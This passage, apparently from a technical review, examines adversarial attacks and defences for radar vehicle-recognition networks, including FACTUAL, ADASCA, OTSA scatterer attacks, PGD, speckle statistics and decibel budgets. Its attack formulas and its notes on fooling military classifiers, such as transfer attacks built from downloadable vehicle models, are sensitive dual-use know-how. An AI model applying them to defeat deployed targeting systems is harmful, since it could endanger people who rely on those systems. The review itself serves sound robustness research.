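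The original attack runs until every scatterer is on the vehicle and the network's confidence in the true type has fallen below about 10%, rather than for a fixed number of steps. In *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR*, Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2024) tested it at full strength on three networks with clean accuracies of 97% to 98%. One scatterer lowered accuracy to between 37.8% and 47.7%, and three lowered it to between 8.0% and 17.1%.

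### How FACTUAL trains a network

1. Cut random patches of 88 × 88 pixels from the 2,747 training images until there are 27,000, or about ten per image.
2. Make two randomly varied copies of each patch, by cropping, flipping, changing the brightness and so on.
3. Add a PGD perturbation to one copy (8/255, seven steps) and three OTSA scatterers to the other (ten steps). Together with the clean patches, this gives 81,000 images.
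4. Pretrain the encoder, which is the network without its last layer, so that images of the same vehicle type get similar representations whether they are clean or altered.
5. Add a linear classification layer and train the whole network with the ordinary classification loss.

Step 4 is supervised contrastive learning. For an image i with representation fᵢ, the loss is:

Lᵢ = −(1/|P(i)|) · Σₚ log[ exp(fᵢ·fₚ/τ) / Σₐ exp(fᵢ·fₐ/τ) ]

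P(i) is the set of other images of the same type, p runs over that set, a runs over all other images, and τ is a constant that sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Suppose τ is 0.1 and all representations have length 1. An image of a T72 has a similarity of 0.9 to one other T72 image and 0.5 to each of nine images of other vehicles. The fraction in the brackets is then 0.86 and the loss is 0.15. If an attack reduces the similarity to the other T72 to 0.5 and raises the similarity to one BTR70 to 0.9, the fraction falls to 0.016 and the loss rises to 4.2. Training reduces this loss by moving the representation of the attacked image back towards those of the T72s.

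RoCL and ACL, two of the label-free methods in the 2021 comparison, push the representations of all different images apart. With ten vehicle types and roughly the same number of images of each, about a tenth of the pairs they push apart show the same type. Using labels prevents this. FACTUAL also differs from UACL in the last stage of training, where it still uses altered images, while UACL fine-tunes on clean images alone.

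Standard adversarial training makes new adversarial examples for every batch, but FACTUAL's fixed total of 81,000 images suggests that Wang and colleagues made theirs once, before training. This difference may matter more than the contrastive loss. They don't say which network they used to compute the examples. It can hardly have been the encoder, because the encoder has no classification layer during pretraining, and so PGD and OTSA would have no classification loss to increase. If they used a separate, ordinarily trained network, FACTUAL learned to resist attacks computed against that network, but not necessarily attacks computed against itself.

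There is also a choice about how to combine two kinds of attack. Writing S₁ for the allowed pixel changes and S₂ for the allowed scatterers, training can minimize the average of the two losses or the larger of them:

average: E[ ½ max over S₁ of L + ½ max over S₂ of L ]

worst case: E[ max over S₁ and S₂ together of L ]

FACTUAL is closer to the average version, with clean images as a third part. The worst-case version matches an attacker who picks whichever attack works, and would train more on the attack that the network handles badly. Neither version covers an attacker who adds both pixel noise and scatterers to the same image.

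### Results under the two attacks

| ResNet50 training | Clean | PGD and OTSA combined | PGD alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.6 | 44.5 | not given |
| FACTUAL | 99.7 | 94.4 | 89.6 |

Wang and colleagues give no separate figure for scatterers. If the two attacks count equally in the 94.4%, accuracy under scatterers alone is about 99.2%, since (89.6 + 99.2)/2 = 94.4. The overall average they report for FACTUAL, 96.1%, supports this inference because it fits equal thirds of clean, PGD and OTSA images. The average for ordinary training, 73.4%, fits neither equal thirds, which would give 62.9%, nor equal halves of clean and attacked images, which would give 72.1%, so that row probably contains an error.

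Average accuracy over two attacks can be higher than accuracy against an attacker who can choose between them. For FACTUAL the difference is small. At most 10.4% of the images fail under PGD and 0.8% under scatterers, so between 88.8% and 89.6% are classified correctly under both. The same calculation gives at most 13.4% for the networks that Peng and colleagues trained on one kind of change. However, the attacks were almost certainly not about equally strong, so this comparison doesn't establish that training on both kinds solves the problem, though it did not lower clean accuracy.

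### The strength of the scatterer test

Three scatterers are enough for a serious test, but ten search steps are probably too few. Peng and colleagues found that the fooling rate of a scatterer attack rises with the number of steps before levelling off, and settled on 90 steps from each of 100 starting arrangements. Each of their steps moves a scatterer by around half a pixel, so ten steps cover about five pixels, a small part of the vehicle's length. Ten steps also change the scatterer's brightness by only about a twentieth of its allowed range. If the OTSA steps in FACTUAL were similar, each scatterer ended up close to its starting position and brightness.

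The result for the undefended network supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues report a combined accuracy of 44.5% for it, so if both attacks count equally, its accuracies under PGD and OTSA must add up to 89.0%. *Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning for Robust SAR Target Recognition* reports that PGD at the same budget left an ordinary ResNet50 with 1.73% accuracy. If PGD was as effective here, accuracy under OTSA would be about 87%, meaning that three scatterers fooled the undefended network on only about one image in eight. Peng and colleagues fooled a ResNet50 with three scatterers 85.3% of the time, though their scatterers could also lie in the shadow. In *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification*, Brignac, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran OTSA with three scatterers on 500 MSTAR images and left their undefended network with 30.51% accuracy.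 With a strong PGD and a strong OTSA, the combined accuracy for ordinary training should be between 5% and 16%, well below the reported 44.5%.

If PGD did reduce accuracy to about 2%, then about 44 points of FACTUAL's 50-point gain in combined accuracy come from higher accuracy against PGD, and only 6 from higher accuracy against OTSA, the scatterer attack.

Transferred examples could also explain the 44.5%. Peng and colleagues found that scatterers computed on one undefended network fooled another only 25.7% of the time, which means about 74% failed. The two undefended control networks from 2021 kept 23% and 29% accuracy under transferred PGD. Averaging the results for the two kinds of attack gives about 50%. Wang and colleagues write that they follow "exactly the same settings" as the 2021 comparison, which computed all its examples on the undefended network. They changed the network and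 the image size, so not every setting was the same, but their statement makes a transferred test more likely.

Whichever explanation is right, FACTUAL's 99.2% under scatterers is not directly comparable with the 46.3% of the AConvNet that Peng and colleagues trained on scatterers. This is because Peng and colleagues trained with a search that needed little computation and tested with a far more thorough one, whereas Wang and colleagues describe the same ten-step attack for both training and testing.

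They also describe their test samples as "unseen", but only the images are new to the network. Their definition of robust accuracy specifies attacks already used in training. They argue, plausibly, that training on two very different kinds of perturbation should also help against unfamiliar attacks, but they did not test this.

### The copied baseline figures

For PGD, Wang and colleagues compare FACTUAL with four defences, using figures they took from the 2021 paper. The table compares those figures with the MSTAR results in the 2021 paper and adds four defences from that paper that they left out. The cells give clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD at 8/255, in per cent, except in the last column, which gives the difference between the two in the 2021 paper.

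| Training | In the FACTUAL comparison | In the source, MSTAR | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 60.47 / 60.47 | 86.23 / 79.13 | 7.10 |
| RoCL | 92.43 / 80.73 | 92.43 / 80.73 | 11.70 |
| ACL | 95.34 / 34.43 | 95.34 / 74.43 | 20.91 |
| UACL | 95.09 / 80.92 | 95.09 / 80.92 | 14.17 |
| TRADES | left out | 90.85 / 80.87 | 9.98 |
| Fast adversarial training | left out | 86.02 / 84.41 | 1.61 |
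| UACL + TRADES | left out | 90.02 / 87.88 | 2.14 |
| UACL + fast adversarial training | left out | 96.99 / 95.38 | 1.61 |

The MSTAR figures for plain adversarial training match the source's row for FUSAR-Ship. The correct figures are 26 points higher on clean images and 19 points higher under PGD. The 34.43% for ACL repeats a misprint in the source. Both errors make FACTUAL look better by comparison.

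The omissions matter more. Wang and colleagues say that FACTUAL outperforms the previous state of the art on both clean and attacked images, but in the source, UACL followed by fast adversarial training scores 95.38% under PGD, nearly six points above FACTUAL's 89.6%. They also say that FACTUAL has the smallest gap between clean and attacked accuracy, at 10.1 points. Five of the eight defences in the source have a smaller gap, including plain adversarial training, whose gap is zero in the row they copied. The gap is also a poor measure, because a network that gives every image the same label also has a gap of zero.

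Even with the right numbers, the comparison would show little. FACTUAL uses ResNet50 and the baselines use the smaller ResNet18. Without a defence, the two networks perform about the same, with 97.86% and 97.65% on clean images in the source. But Wang and colleagues got 99.6% from an ordinary ResNet50, so their training set-up was better before they added any defence, perhaps because of the extra patches. Part of FACTUAL's 4.6-point lead over UACL on clean images therefore comes from the set-up.

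The baseline figures also come from transferred attacks, so the table does not support a ranking, however Wang and colleagues attacked their own network. If they attacked it directly, FACTUAL faced a harder test than the baselines, and the table understates its relative robustness. If they used transferred examples too, all the figures are upper limits that may exceed the true values by unknown amounts, and the attacks were computed on different source networks.

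### What the advance amounts to

FACTUAL's best-supported result is its clean accuracy, which doesn't depend on any attack. It makes perhaps seven errors on 2,425 clean images. The fair comparison is the same team's ordinarily trained ResNet50, which makes about ten, and the difference is within sampling error. In the 2021 experiments, plain adversarial training lowered ResNet18's clean accuracy by more than 11 points. A network that trains on clean, PGD and scatterer images together can evidently keep its clean accuracy, though the attacked images may have been easy to classify.

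The experiments don't show which part of the method helps. Wang and colleagues credit the labels in the contrastive stage, but the only methods without labels in their comparison come from another paper and use a different network. A ResNet50 trained on the same 81,000 images with the ordinary loss alone would isolate the effect of contrastive pretraining. Two more networks, one trained without the PGD images and one without the scatterer images, would show whether the two kinds of training help or hinder each other. They might hinder each other, since AConvNet lost 28.5 points under PGD when it was trained on scatterers.

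### Tests on a perturbation left out of training

No published study seems to have trained a radar classifier on several kinds of perturbation and then tested it on a kind left out of training. *ARMOR* trains only on PGD and defines robustness as accuracy under PGD. *Analyzing the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep SAR Classification Models* comes closer because it tested PGD-trained networks against several attacks not used in training, but those attacks all make small pixel changes and none adds scatterers. Brignac and colleagues tested one defence against FGSM, PGD, OTSA and SMGAA, but it works by voting over synthesized views at test time and involves no training on attacked images.

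In 2024, Ye and colleagues tried to detect scatterer attacks instead of resisting them. Their networks have random weights, and the method flags an image when different draws of the weights give conflicting results. At a threshold that allowed false alarms on 20% of clean images, it caught 81% to 92% of the attacked ones. The networks needed no attacked images in training, which should help with unfamiliar attacks. But the team chose the threshold separately for each number of scatterers, using 50 images altered by the attack under test, so this study did not test the method on an unseen attack either.

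A proper test would need changes that differ in kind from those used in training. Training on OTSA and testing on SMGAA would prove little, because both use the same scattering formula and parameter limits. Smooth warps of the image or surface changes that weaken the vehicle's echo would be better, since PGD and OTSA training include nothing like either. Warps are easy to apply to MSTAR, but weakened echoes are harder because the published attacks render them from a three-dimensional model of the vehicle, and MSTAR supplies only measured images.

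## Adversarial training on simulated images for use on measured ones

Programs that render radar images from 3D vehicle models can supply training data for vehicles that nobody has measured. In *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022) trained networks only on simulated images and tested them on measured images from MSTAR. Adversarial training raised a ResNet18's accuracy from 50.5% to 66.7%, and the complete method reached 75.3%. By 2026 the same team, at the French company Scalian, had reached 87%. The team makes small changes to the training images to stand in for the differences between simulation and measurement, not to prepare the network for an attacker. None of its studies reports an attack on measured images.

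### Simulated vehicles that differ from the real ones

A simulator needs only a model of the vehicle, a description of its materials and the radar's settings. Camus and colleagues used MOCEM, which Scalian develops for the French defence ministry. MOCEM searches the model for the plates and corners that dominate the echo and calculates each one's contribution from a formula. The team downloaded one ready-made model for each of the ten MSTAR types and did not correct these models to match the vehicles in the measured images.

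The vehicle models were wrong in many details. The bulldozer's blade was raised, while the real one lay on the ground. The ZIL131 truck was 40 cm too long and had no front winch. Parts at the rear of the BTR60 sat too high and formed corners that produced echoes absent from the measured images. Camus and colleagues considered such errors realistic, since an army rarely has an exact model of an enemy vehicle.

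The test set had 3,203 measured images instead of the usual 2,425, because it included two more individual BMP2s and two more T72s. The networks also could not identify a vehicle by the ground around it, because their training images did not show MSTAR's ground. Both differences make the test harder than the standard one, on which ordinary networks score near 99%.

Camus and colleagues tested how much recognition depends on the individual vehicle by training an older network on measured images that included only one T72. It recognised 93.4% of the test images of that T72 but 71.6% of those of the other two T72s. Their method, trained on simulated images alone, recognised 77.2% of the images of all three. Part of that lead may come from the classifier, since their method averaged ten larger networks.

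### Earlier results on SAMPLE

A year earlier, Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) had reported a more optimistic result in *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR*. They also trained only on simulated images, and reached over 95% accuracy on measured ones. They used SAMPLE, a public set of 1,345 measured images of ten vehicle types, each paired with a simulation of the same vehicle from the same direction. Their remedies for overfitting included random noise, dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training), label smoothing (training towards slightly less than full confidence), adversarial training with PGD, and averaging several networks.

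SAMPLE makes the task unusually easy. Its simulations use models of the actual vehicles in the measurement campaign, refined using notes and photographs. Each measured image is also shifted to put the vehicle exactly where it is in the simulated one, which requires knowing the vehicle's type in advance.

Camus and colleagues tried the same methods on two harder tests. For the first, they kept SAMPLE's simulations but undid the alignment and added measured images of other BMP2s and T72s. For the second, they trained on their MOCEM images and tested on MSTAR. Training in both tests also included random shifts of up to five pixels. The table gives the accuracy of single ResNet18 networks in per cent.

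| Training | Original SAMPLE | Harder SAMPLE | MOCEM to MSTAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.84 | 38.53 | 43.06 |
| Adversarial | 76.78 | 47.81 | 54.48 |
| Noise and dropout | 88.28 | 56.26 | 30.01 |
| Label smoothing, noise and dropout | 91.09 | 54.84 | 31.42 |
| Adversarial, noise and dropout | 89.50 | 66.06 | 36.94 |

Adversarial training alone added 9 to 13 points in all three tests. Noise and dropout added 24 points on the original SAMPLE but subtracted 13 on the MOCEM images. Combining adversarial training with noise and dropout added only 1.2 more points on the original SAMPLE, so it contributed little to the 2021 result, and its benefit became clear only when the simulated vehicles no longer matched the measured ones.

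A plausible reason is that adversarial changes target the features a network relies on, which random noise rarely disturbs. If the network identifies the BTR60 by a faint pattern that exists only in the simulation, FGSM or PGD will tend to alter that pattern, and training on the altered images will then reduce the network's reliance on it. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), a study of SAMPLE images and other radar data, uses the approach of Inkawhich and colleagues for its baseline classifiers.

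### The recipe of the 2022 study

Adversarial training alone left accuracy at 54%, so Camus and colleagues combined it with domain randomization. This technique from robotics varies a simulation so widely that the real world may fall within the simulated range.

1. Simulate each of the ten vehicles at depression angles of 16°, 17° and 18° and at every half degree of azimuth, which gives 21,600 images.
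2. On every pass through the data, draw new conditions for each image. Resolution varies from about 0.2 to 0.35 metres in both directions, the average brightness of the ground from −20 to −5 dB, and thermal noise from −25 to −15 dB. The statistical distribution of the ground clutter varies too.
3. Shift the image by up to five pixels in each direction.
4. Find the points on the vehicle that exceed half the maximum amplitude, and set a random half of them to zero.
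5. Apply an FGSM change with an L2 length of at most 2.
6. Train the network on the altered image with its original label.
7. After training, average the answers of ten networks over 20 shifted copies of each test image.

Step 4 discourages the network from depending on any one bright corner, which the real vehicle may lack. It also exposes the network to some missing echoes, which training on added scatterers does not. However, it removes points at random, while an attacker would choose the most damaging ones.

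With an L2 budget, the usual form of the change in step 5 is:

x′ = x + 2 · g/‖g‖, where g = ∇ₓL

If pixels run from 0 to 1 and the image is 128 pixels square, a change of length 2 spread evenly would move each pixel by 4/255. The actual change is uneven because pixels with large gradients move furthest. FGSM with an L∞ limit moves nearly every pixel by the same amount, including thousands of background pixels. Camus and colleagues don't explain why they got better results with the L2 limit than with the L∞ limit of Inkawhich and colleagues, but this difference may be the reason.

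### What each part added

Camus and colleagues removed the parts one after another, so each row of the table also leaves out everything removed in the rows above it. They averaged each result over many training runs.

| Version | Accuracy on MSTAR (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 75.34 |
| Without shifted copies at test time | 74.24 |
| One network instead of ten | 73.36 |
| ResNet18 instead of the larger DenseNet121 | 66.70 |
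| Without adversarial training | 50.48 |
| Without domain randomization | 43.06 or 25.53 |
| Without random shifts | 23.52 or 19.26 |

The last two rows each have two figures because a simulation without randomization needs a fixed brightness for the ground. The higher figures are for −15 dB, which is close to MSTAR's true average, and the lower ones are for −20 dB. A poor guess can therefore lower the result by up to 17.5 points. Randomization removes the need to guess and improves on the best fixed level by 7.4 points.

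Adversarial training adds 16.2 points, far more than sampling error could explain on 3,203 images, but the figure depends on the order in which components are removed. In the earlier test, PGD training added 11.4 points with random shifts and no other randomization, and only 3.7 points without shifts. Adversarial training thus seems to help more when the simulated images are already varied, although the switch from PGD to FGSM may account for part of the increase.

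The table treats domain randomization as a single step, so it does not show how much bright-point removal, changes in resolution and changes in thermal noise each contributed. Camus and colleagues left testing them separately for later. The average also hides large differences between vehicles. The complete method recognised 95.9% of the 2S1 images, but only 59.0% of the BTR60 images, whose model had the false corners, and 47.6% of the BRDM2 images.

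### Why FGSM may have done better than PGD

Camus and colleagues found that training on FGSM changes gave better results than training on PGD changes. They called this surprising, because PGD comes closer to the worst change within the budget, but noted that others had seen the same when training networks to resist attacks. FGSM also needs much less computation. It adds one forward and backward pass to each training step, while the PGD used by Inkawhich and colleagues added 50. The study gives no accuracies for this comparison. The nearest PGD figure, 54.48%, comes from training without domain randomization, so it can't be used to measure the difference.

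The finding is weak evidence about which method gives better protection. Single-step training is known to risk catastrophic overfitting to one-step changes, which would ruin a classifier's results in a test of protection but would not show up in a test on unaltered measured images. PGD may also have been too strong for the purpose. Learning to withstand the worst change can reduce accuracy on unaltered images, as it did in the 2021 comparison of defences, and only accuracy on unaltered images matters here.

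Camus and colleagues may also have chosen FGSM, the L2 limit and the value of 2 by comparing accuracy on the MSTAR test images. If so, accuracy on a new set of measurements would probably be slightly lower than 75.3%.

### Better simulators in 2025 and 2026

Most of the later progress came from the simulation. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) compared MOCEM with Salsa, a newer simulator that traces rays through up to five bounces, using the same vehicle models and the same training method, now called ADASCA. Networks trained on MOCEM images reached 80.58% accuracy, an improvement the team credits to finer placement of echoes between pixels. Networks trained on Salsa images reached 86.35%, and networks trained on both reached 87.91%. Many of the remaining errors were between two similar tanks, with 20.4% of the T72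 images labelled as T62s.

For comparison, the same study cites a 2025 result of almost 71% on MSTAR by Delhommé and colleagues, who also trained only on MOCEM images and randomly varied the parameters of the scattering centers.

The 2025 study also addresses the worry about tuning. The team repeated the experiment on measurements of different vehicles taken with a different radar, and the people who ran the simulations and trained the networks never saw the test images. The study reports similar results but gives no figures.

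In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) turned to echoes that bounce between the vehicle and the ground. Accuracy was 77.93% when the simulation left out these echoes, 79.43% when it included them with perfectly flat ground, and 82.34% to 86.42% with nine kinds of rough ground. Choosing one of the nine at random each time an image came up in training gave 86.5%, and averaging five networks trained this way gave 87%. The random choice matched the best single surface without anyone having to know which surface was best.

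Both later studies kept most of the 2022 training method, and the 2026 paper explicitly describes the FGSM step. Neither study trained a version without adversarial training, so the only measurement of its benefit is still the 16.2-point gain from 2022, obtained with a less accurate simulator. The benefit may be smaller now because a better simulator leaves a smaller gap between simulated and measured images.

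### Too few images, and robust overfitting

Adversarial training needs more data than ordinary training because the network must classify an image correctly under every allowed change, not just in its original form. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that, for a simple kind of data, this can take far more examples, whatever the training method. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) work through a case in which one labelled example of d pixels is enough for ordinary classification, but the number of examples needed to resist L∞ changes grows at least as fast as √d. A single noisy example gives weights that are slightly wrong at every pixel. These errors mostly cancel on an ordinary image, but an attacker can exploit all of them at once. A network with too few examples can also memorize the attacked training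 images, and its robust accuracy then keeps rising on the training set while falling on the test set. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, call this robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, which has 18 times as many training images as MSTAR, robust accuracy at 8/255 peaked at 56.8% partway through training and ended at 48.6%. Random crops help little on MSTAR. Cutting the 2,747 training images into 27,000 patches, as the FACTUAL team did, teaches the network to ignore the vehicle's position, but all the patches from one image show the same vehicle from the same angle, with the same speckle and ground.

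The usual remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the point in training when robust accuracy was highest. Rice and colleagues also tried stronger penalties on large weights and two ways of altering the training images, but none of these did better by itself. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes early stopping as only a partial solution. The problem is also worse at the larger budgets that radar studies favour. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that it was more severe at 8/255 than at 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

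Early stopping is difficult with a small radar dataset because it needs separate validation images. Setting aside a fifth of MSTAR's training set would leave about 220 images per vehicle type. Choosing the stopping point on the test images keeps the full training set but inflates the reported accuracy. There is little direct evidence of robust overfitting on MSTAR. However, the steep drops in accuracy with a tenth of the labels in the 2021 comparison and the poor results on FUSAR-Ship both suggest that a shortage of images limits adversarial training.

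Unlike cropping, simulation can supply new views. In a smaller test with five vehicle types and a 70° range of directions, Camus and colleagues (2022) raised the number of simulated training images from 386 to 2,215 by spacing the angles more closely. Accuracy on measured images rose from 64.08% to 78.82%, almost as large a gain as from adversarial training. It remains unclear whether extra simulated images would also improve robust accuracy, because the test included no attack.

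### Accuracy on measured images and resistance to attack

Adversarial training can improve both accuracy on measured images and resistance to attack, so the two are easy to confuse. The difference between a measured image and its simulation depends on the vehicle, the ground and the radar, but not on the network. An attacker, however, studies the network and picks the change that harms it most. A network can therefore classify every measured image correctly and still fail under attack.

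In *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2024) trained eleven ordinary networks on the measured SAMPLE images, and each classified at least 99.8% of those images correctly. Random noise caused errors on less than 0.2% of the images on average, but white-box PGD at 16/255 fooled a ResNet18 on 99.6% of them and a ConvNeXt, a newer image network, on 99.9%.

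Adversarial training can reduce accuracy on some kinds of images that differ from the training set, according to a finding cited in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025). The gain on MSTAR is therefore evidence only about these simulators and measurements, and it can't serve as an indirect measure of robustness.

Of the three Scalian studies, only the one from 2026 mentions attacks at test time, and it uses them to make simulated test images differ more from the training images. The team simulated counterparts of all 3,203 MSTAR test images and applied adversarial changes to them. The networks classified 93.59% of the altered images correctly. The paper doesn't state the perturbation budget, the network used to compute the changes, or the accuracy on the simulated images without them. The same networks scored about 87% on unaltered measured images, so the attacked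 simulations were evidently easier to classify than real measurements, and the attack was probably mild.

The ADASCA networks may well resist small changes to an image better than ordinary networks do, since they trained on such changes. But those changes were to simulated images, so the protection may be weaker on measured ones. Their worst-case accuracy on MSTAR can't exceed their clean accuracy, which is 75.3% for the 2022 method and 87% for the 2026 one. A direct test would compare networks trained with and without the FGSM step by attacking both on the measured images, using white-box PGD with many steps and several restarts. This would need no new simulations.

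Such a test should also include transferred attacks, because training on simulated images may make a classifier easier to copy. Peng and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet18 on SAMPLE's simulations and used it to compute PGD changes without any measured images. When added to the measured images, these changes fooled the eleven networks 25.0% of the time on average, and 47.4% after the team modified the ResNet18 to make its attacks transfer better. Those eleven networks had trained on measured images, which an attacker would struggle to obtain. The Scalian networks trained on simulations of vehicle models that an attacker could also download from the internet.

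## Speckle, background clutter and the meaning of a small perturbation

A pixel budget usually allows the same change at a bright corner of a tank as in the dark grass behind it. At 8/255, that change can more than double the brightness of a dark background pixel but hardly alter a bright one. In much of an image, it may be smaller than the speckle already there. The background matters because MSTAR networks can use it to identify the vehicle. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a network on images with the vehicle removed, and it still classified 73.3% of the test images correctly.

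### The statistics of speckle

Speckle comes from interference among the echoes in a resolution cell, which arrive with different phases. Where they mostly reinforce each other the pixel is bright, and where they mostly cancel it is dark. The usual model is multiplicative:

y = x · s

Here x is the amplitude that the pixel would have without speckle, and s is a random factor with an average of 1. For intensity, which is the square of amplitude, *A speckle filter for Sentinel-1 SAR Ground Range Detected data* (2021) gives the factor a gamma distribution with variance 1/L. L is the number of looks, meaning independent images averaged together. With a single look, which preserves the finest resolution, amplitude follows a Rayleigh distribution. If b is the scale of that distribution, its mean is b√(π/2) and its standard deviation is b√((4 − π)/2), so their ratio is:

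√(4/π − 1) ≈ 0.523

The ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is the same at every average brightness, a property that *Change detection in SAR time-series based on the coefficient of variation* (2019) uses to find changes in repeated radar images. On a patch of ground with an average brightness of 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.105, or about 27/255, which is more than three times a perturbation budget of 8/255. Nine in ten pixels on this patch have a brightness between 0.05 and 0.39.

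The model works best for grass, soil and forest. On the vehicle, a single corner can dominate a cell, and its echo varies much less than the sum of many weak echoes.

### Why a smaller change can do more harm

If a network classifies vehicles correctly despite random variation of 27/255, it may seem odd that 8/255 can mislead it. Goodfellow and colleagues' weighted-sum argument helps to explain this. On an image of n = 88 × 88 pixels, a chosen pattern shifts the score about √n = 88 times as far as random changes of the same size. Here the speckle's standard deviation, s, is larger than the attacker's ε, so the ratio of the two shifts is:

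(ε/s) · √n = (8/27) · 88 ≈ 26

The adversarial perturbation is less than a third as large as the speckle but about 26 times as effective. The true factor is probably somewhat lower than 26, because speckle is partly correlated between neighbouring MSTAR pixels.

Speckle is also very unlikely to produce the harmful pattern by chance. If it raises or lowers each pixel at random, about half of the 7,744 pixels move in the attacker's direction, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 percentage points. A training set can therefore contain speckle in every image and still include nothing like an adversarial pattern.

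Speckle makes it harder for an attacker who has to act before the radar takes its image, because the best pixel changes depend on speckle the attacker can't know in advance. Peng and colleagues tested something similar by adding random noise to attacked images, and PGD's average fooling rate fell only from 53.8% to 49.4%. But the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, or 2.6/255, so it was much weaker than speckle on all but the darkest ground.

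### What 8/255 means in decibels

Radar engineers usually compare echo strengths in decibels. A change in amplitude from x to x′ is 20·log₁₀(x′/x) dB. The brightness values in the table are invented for illustration, and pixel values are proportional to amplitude.

| Pixel | Brightness | Effect of adding 8/255 | Size of a 1 dB rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark grass | 0.02 | +8.2 dB | 0.6/255 |
| Brighter ground | 0.2 | +1.3 dB | 6/255 |
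| Corner on the vehicle | 0.8 | +0.3 dB | 25/255 |

With the same budget, an attacker can multiply the power of the grass pixel by 6.6 or set the pixel to zero, but can raise the power of the corner by only 8%. The budget equals one standard deviation of speckle where the average brightness is 0.06. On darker ground the attacker can overwrite the natural texture, while on brighter ground the speckle is larger than the change.

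The change to the echoes that 8/255 allows also depends on how each team prepares its images, so two papers that both report accuracy at 8/255 may have allowed quite different changes. Peng and colleagues scale the pixels of each image to between 0 and 1, so 8/255 stands for a stronger echo if the vehicle has one very bright corner. Shaya uses the logarithm of the amplitude. If such a scale covered 50 dB, 8/255 would be about 1.6 dB at every pixel. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, used images from MSTAR's official conversion tool, which also enhances contrast and so brightens the vehicles and some of the clutter (the echoes from the background).

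Scaling to the brightest point also lets an attacker dim a whole image. If an added reflector is 0.5 dB stronger than anything on the vehicle, rescaling lowers every other pixel by 5.6%. A pixel at 0.8 drops by 11/255, which exceeds the usual budget, although uniform dimming by half a decibel is trivial in radar terms. When Peng and colleagues allowed a single scatterer to be that bright, its average fooling rate rose from 45.6% to 69.0%. They attributed the rise to suppression of the vehicle's own echoes, though the brighter scatterer may have contributed too.

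### Budgets in proportion to brightness

A budget in decibels would limit the relative change instead:

|20·log₁₀(x′ᵢ/xᵢ)| ≤ b for every pixel i

This is an ordinary L∞ budget on the logarithm of the image. PGD needs only a small adjustment, because taking a logarithm doesn't change the sign of the gradient. Each step multiplies the pixel instead of adding to it:

x ← x · exp(α · sign(∇ₓL))

The projection then keeps each pixel within b decibels of its original value. A pixel with value zero could never change, so a practical version would set a small minimum brightness.

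A decibel budget suits an attacker who changes how strongly a surface reflects, for example with an absorbing coating, because the change multiplies an existing echo. It poorly models an attacker who places a reflector in a dark area or transmits a false echo, either of which can brighten a pixel by tens of decibels. Neither kind of budget covers both attackers.

No published study seems to have adversarially trained a SAR classifier with a proportional or decibel budget. Several recent methods use random multiplicative changes instead. *SARMAE* (2025) trains a network to reconstruct images from versions with added speckle, and *PCM-SAR* (2025) adds speckle whose strength depends on the local texture. *SARATR-X-v2* (2026) describes a pretraining method whose targets are image features rather than raw pixels. Its stability test multiplied each of 64 images by five random patterns, and the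 targets changed much less than the pixels did. Such training may well help with speckle, but random patterns rarely include the harmful ones.

Limiting where the attacker may act also makes a pixel budget more realistic. *Energy-Based Adversarial Example Detection for SAR Images* (2022) argues that changing the reflection of a whole scene would be costly, and compares attacks on the full MSTAR image with attacks confined to a box around the vehicle, to the vehicle and its shadow, or to the vehicle alone. Attacks on the full image succeeded nearly every time. Few of those confined to the vehicle succeeded more than 10% of the time, although the Carlini–Wagner attack, which has no fixed limit per pixel, remained fairly effective. The vehicle covers fewer pixels, which must explain part of the drop. Another reason may be that, judging by the decibel figures, 8/255 is a very small change to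 the vehicle's brightest points.

Su, Quan and Cai (2025), in *Optimal Adversarial Sample Generation Method in SAR ATR*, define a small perturbation by how noticeable it is. They weighed classification accuracy against LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, and used an object-detection network to find when the perturbation becomes detectable. Their preferred setting was 0.031, almost exactly 8/255, where accuracy fell to 28.81% and the LPIPS distance was 0.407. LPIPS was fitted to people's judgements of photographs, so it is a doubtful guide to what a radar analyst would notice.

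### The speckle-variant attack and filtering

Since adversarial patterns and speckle both look like fine grain, a filter that removes speckle might remove the attack as well. Peng and colleagues tested this on eight undefended networks, using simple filters and several attacks. One was the speckle-variant attack (SVA), which members of the same team had designed to fool networks that the attacker can't access. Each step works like this:

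1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
2. Smooth the gradient with a 15 × 15 Gaussian filter.
3. Set it to zero outside a mask, apparently the one that covers the vehicle and its shadow.
4. Scale the result to a fixed L2 length and add it to the image.

The formula for this version of the attack contains no model of speckle, despite the attack's name. The smoothing produces soft blotches, probably coarser than the grain of real speckle, while a PGD pattern can change sign from one pixel to the next. The table gives the average fooling rate in per cent. SVA and both versions of PGD had the largest of the three perturbation budgets, and Carlini–Wagner had no budget because it searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier.

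| Attack | No filter | Added noise | Gaussian filter | Median filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVA | 85.6 | 85.1 | 83.4 | 77.0 |
| PGD, all pixels | 53.8 | 49.4 | 12.1 | 7.6 |
| PGD, few pixels | 80.4 | 80.0 | 39.8 | 0.2 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 99.8 | 19.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

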